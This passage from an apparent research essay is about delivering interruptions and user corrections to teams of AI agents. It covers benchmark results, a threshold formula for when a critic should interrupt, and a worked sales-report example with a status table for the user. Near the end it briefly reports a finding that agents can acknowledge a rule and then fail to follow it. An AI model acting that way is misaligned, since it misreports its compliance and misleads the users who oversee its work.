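Interruptions helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. The largest gain there was 2.8 percentage points. MiniMax lost 30 points on GAIA, which had only 30 tasks, but it also lost about 26 points on the 100 HotPotQA questions.

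Most of the harm seems to have come from the interruptions themselves rather than from the critic's poor timing. Qwen answered 51% of the HotPotQA questions correctly when the critic chose when to interrupt, and 49% when the harness interrupted about as often but at random times. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. More detailed feedback helped Qwen a little but lowered MiniMax's success rate from 37% to 25%.

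Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating p, r and d on a small set of tasks before using a critic. In their trial with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, p was about 89%, r 12% and d 56%, so the threshold was 82%. The formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points, close to the 4.7 points that the best method achieved. Interruptions produced a net gain even though they ruined more than half the runs that would have succeeded, because there were very few such runs.

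A user's correction should have a higher r than these warnings, because it contains information the agent couldn't have known. InterruptBench allows a rough comparison. When the later message added a requirement, Opus 4.5 failed 143 tasks without the message and completed 70 of those with it, so r was 49%. It completed 22 tasks without the message and failed one of those with it, so d was about 5%. These values give a threshold of only about 8.5%. The estimate of d is very uncertain because it rests on 22 tasks. Also, every message in the benchmark concerned the work of the agent that received it.

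A harness could also use the formula to choose which agents to tell, although Vasudev and colleagues don't propose or test this use. For each agent, p would be the chance that its work fails the corrected request if it isn't told. A and B are almost certain to fail if the analysis needs net revenue and A has collected only gross figures. The planner's next delegation message is also likely to be wrong. A sub-agent looking up the managers' addresses has a p near zero, so a message about revenue could only distract it.

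The values of r and d would also differ between agents, and users can't run 50 trial tasks for every correction. The formula also treats all failures as equally bad, although a wrong email matters more than a wasted paragraph. STEAM includes such costs but assumes that a teammate who gets the message will act on it correctly. A harness would need at least rough estimates of both the costs of failure and the chance that each agent will act on the message correctly.

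### The sales report under the four rules

Suppose A has finished collecting gross figures, B has written two paragraphs, and C has emailed one manager and is about to email the second. The planner will soon start a new sub-agent to make slides. The user types "use net revenue, not gross" to B. The table assumes that each agent acts on the messages it gets, though earlier sections gave good reason to doubt this assumption.

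| Who gets the correction | A's figures | B's text | C's emails | Planner's next delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | Stay gross unless B asks A for more data | B rewrites it if it can find the returns and discounts | The second email has gross figures | Asks for slides with gross revenue |
| B and the planner | The planner sends A back for the missing data | B rewrites it when the data arrives | The second email may go out before the planner warns C | Asks for net revenue, or checks with the user |
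| Every agent | A collects the data, and B may do the same | B rewrites it, perhaps with its own data | C changes the emails and may write to the first manager again | Asks for net revenue |
| Agents that depend on the changed part of a shared plan | The plan marks them as incomplete and gives A a new task | B waits for the new data | C waits if the plan shows that the emails quote B's or A's figures | Uses the plan's current instruction |

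If the user wanted net revenue only in the analysis, telling every agent does the most damage, because agent C would change emails that were already correct. Telling only agent B keeps those emails unchanged, but B may still lack the data it needs. If the user wanted net revenue everywhere, telling only B leaves most of the work wrong.

A shared plan handles both cases best, provided that it records the right dependencies. If nobody has noted that C's emails quote revenue, C won't get a warning. The harness should therefore always give the planner a copy, so that the planner can look for affected work that the plan doesn't show. For the sales report, the whole process could work as follows:

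1. The harness gives the user's exact words to B and the planner, and pauses C before its next email.
2. The planner changes the revenue measure for the analysis and adds a task for A to collect returns and discounts.
3. The planner asks the user whether the change also applies to the emails and the slides.
4. If it does, C uses net figures in the remaining emails, and the user decides whether the first manager should get a correction. If it doesn't, C continues with gross figures.
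5. The planner writes the delegation message for the slides from the updated plan.

The pause in step 1 is worth the short delay because C can't take back an email. The harness doesn't need to pause the sub-agent that is looking up addresses. For a small team on a short task, a shared plan may take more work than it saves, and telling the planner and the agent the user addressed would usually be enough.

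### What the user should see

Levesque, in *Task-Oriented Dialogue as a Consequence of Joint Activity*, argues that people working on a task together confirm things and ask for clarification because the task is a joint one. A user correcting a team needs the same kind of response, but "message received" from B would say nothing about the emails or the slides. In the example, the harness could show the following while the planner waits for an answer:

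| Part of the work | Status |
|---|---|
| Correction | "Use net revenue, not gross", sent to B and copied to the planner |
| Figures (A) | Collecting returns and discounts |
| Analysis (B) | Correction delivered; two paragraphs still use gross revenue |
| Emails (C) | Paused; one email with gross figures has already gone out |
| Slides | Not started |
| Questions for the user | Should the emails and slides also use net revenue? If so, should the first manager get a correction? |

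The harness should take as much of this as possible from its own records and from the email server. Zhou and colleagues found that an agent can acknowledge a rule and then fail to follow it, so the analysis should count as corrected only after the finished text has been checked. If an agent doesn't confirm receipt within a time limit, the harness can resend the correction, as STEAM's team leader does with an unanswered order, and show the user which agent hasn't replied.
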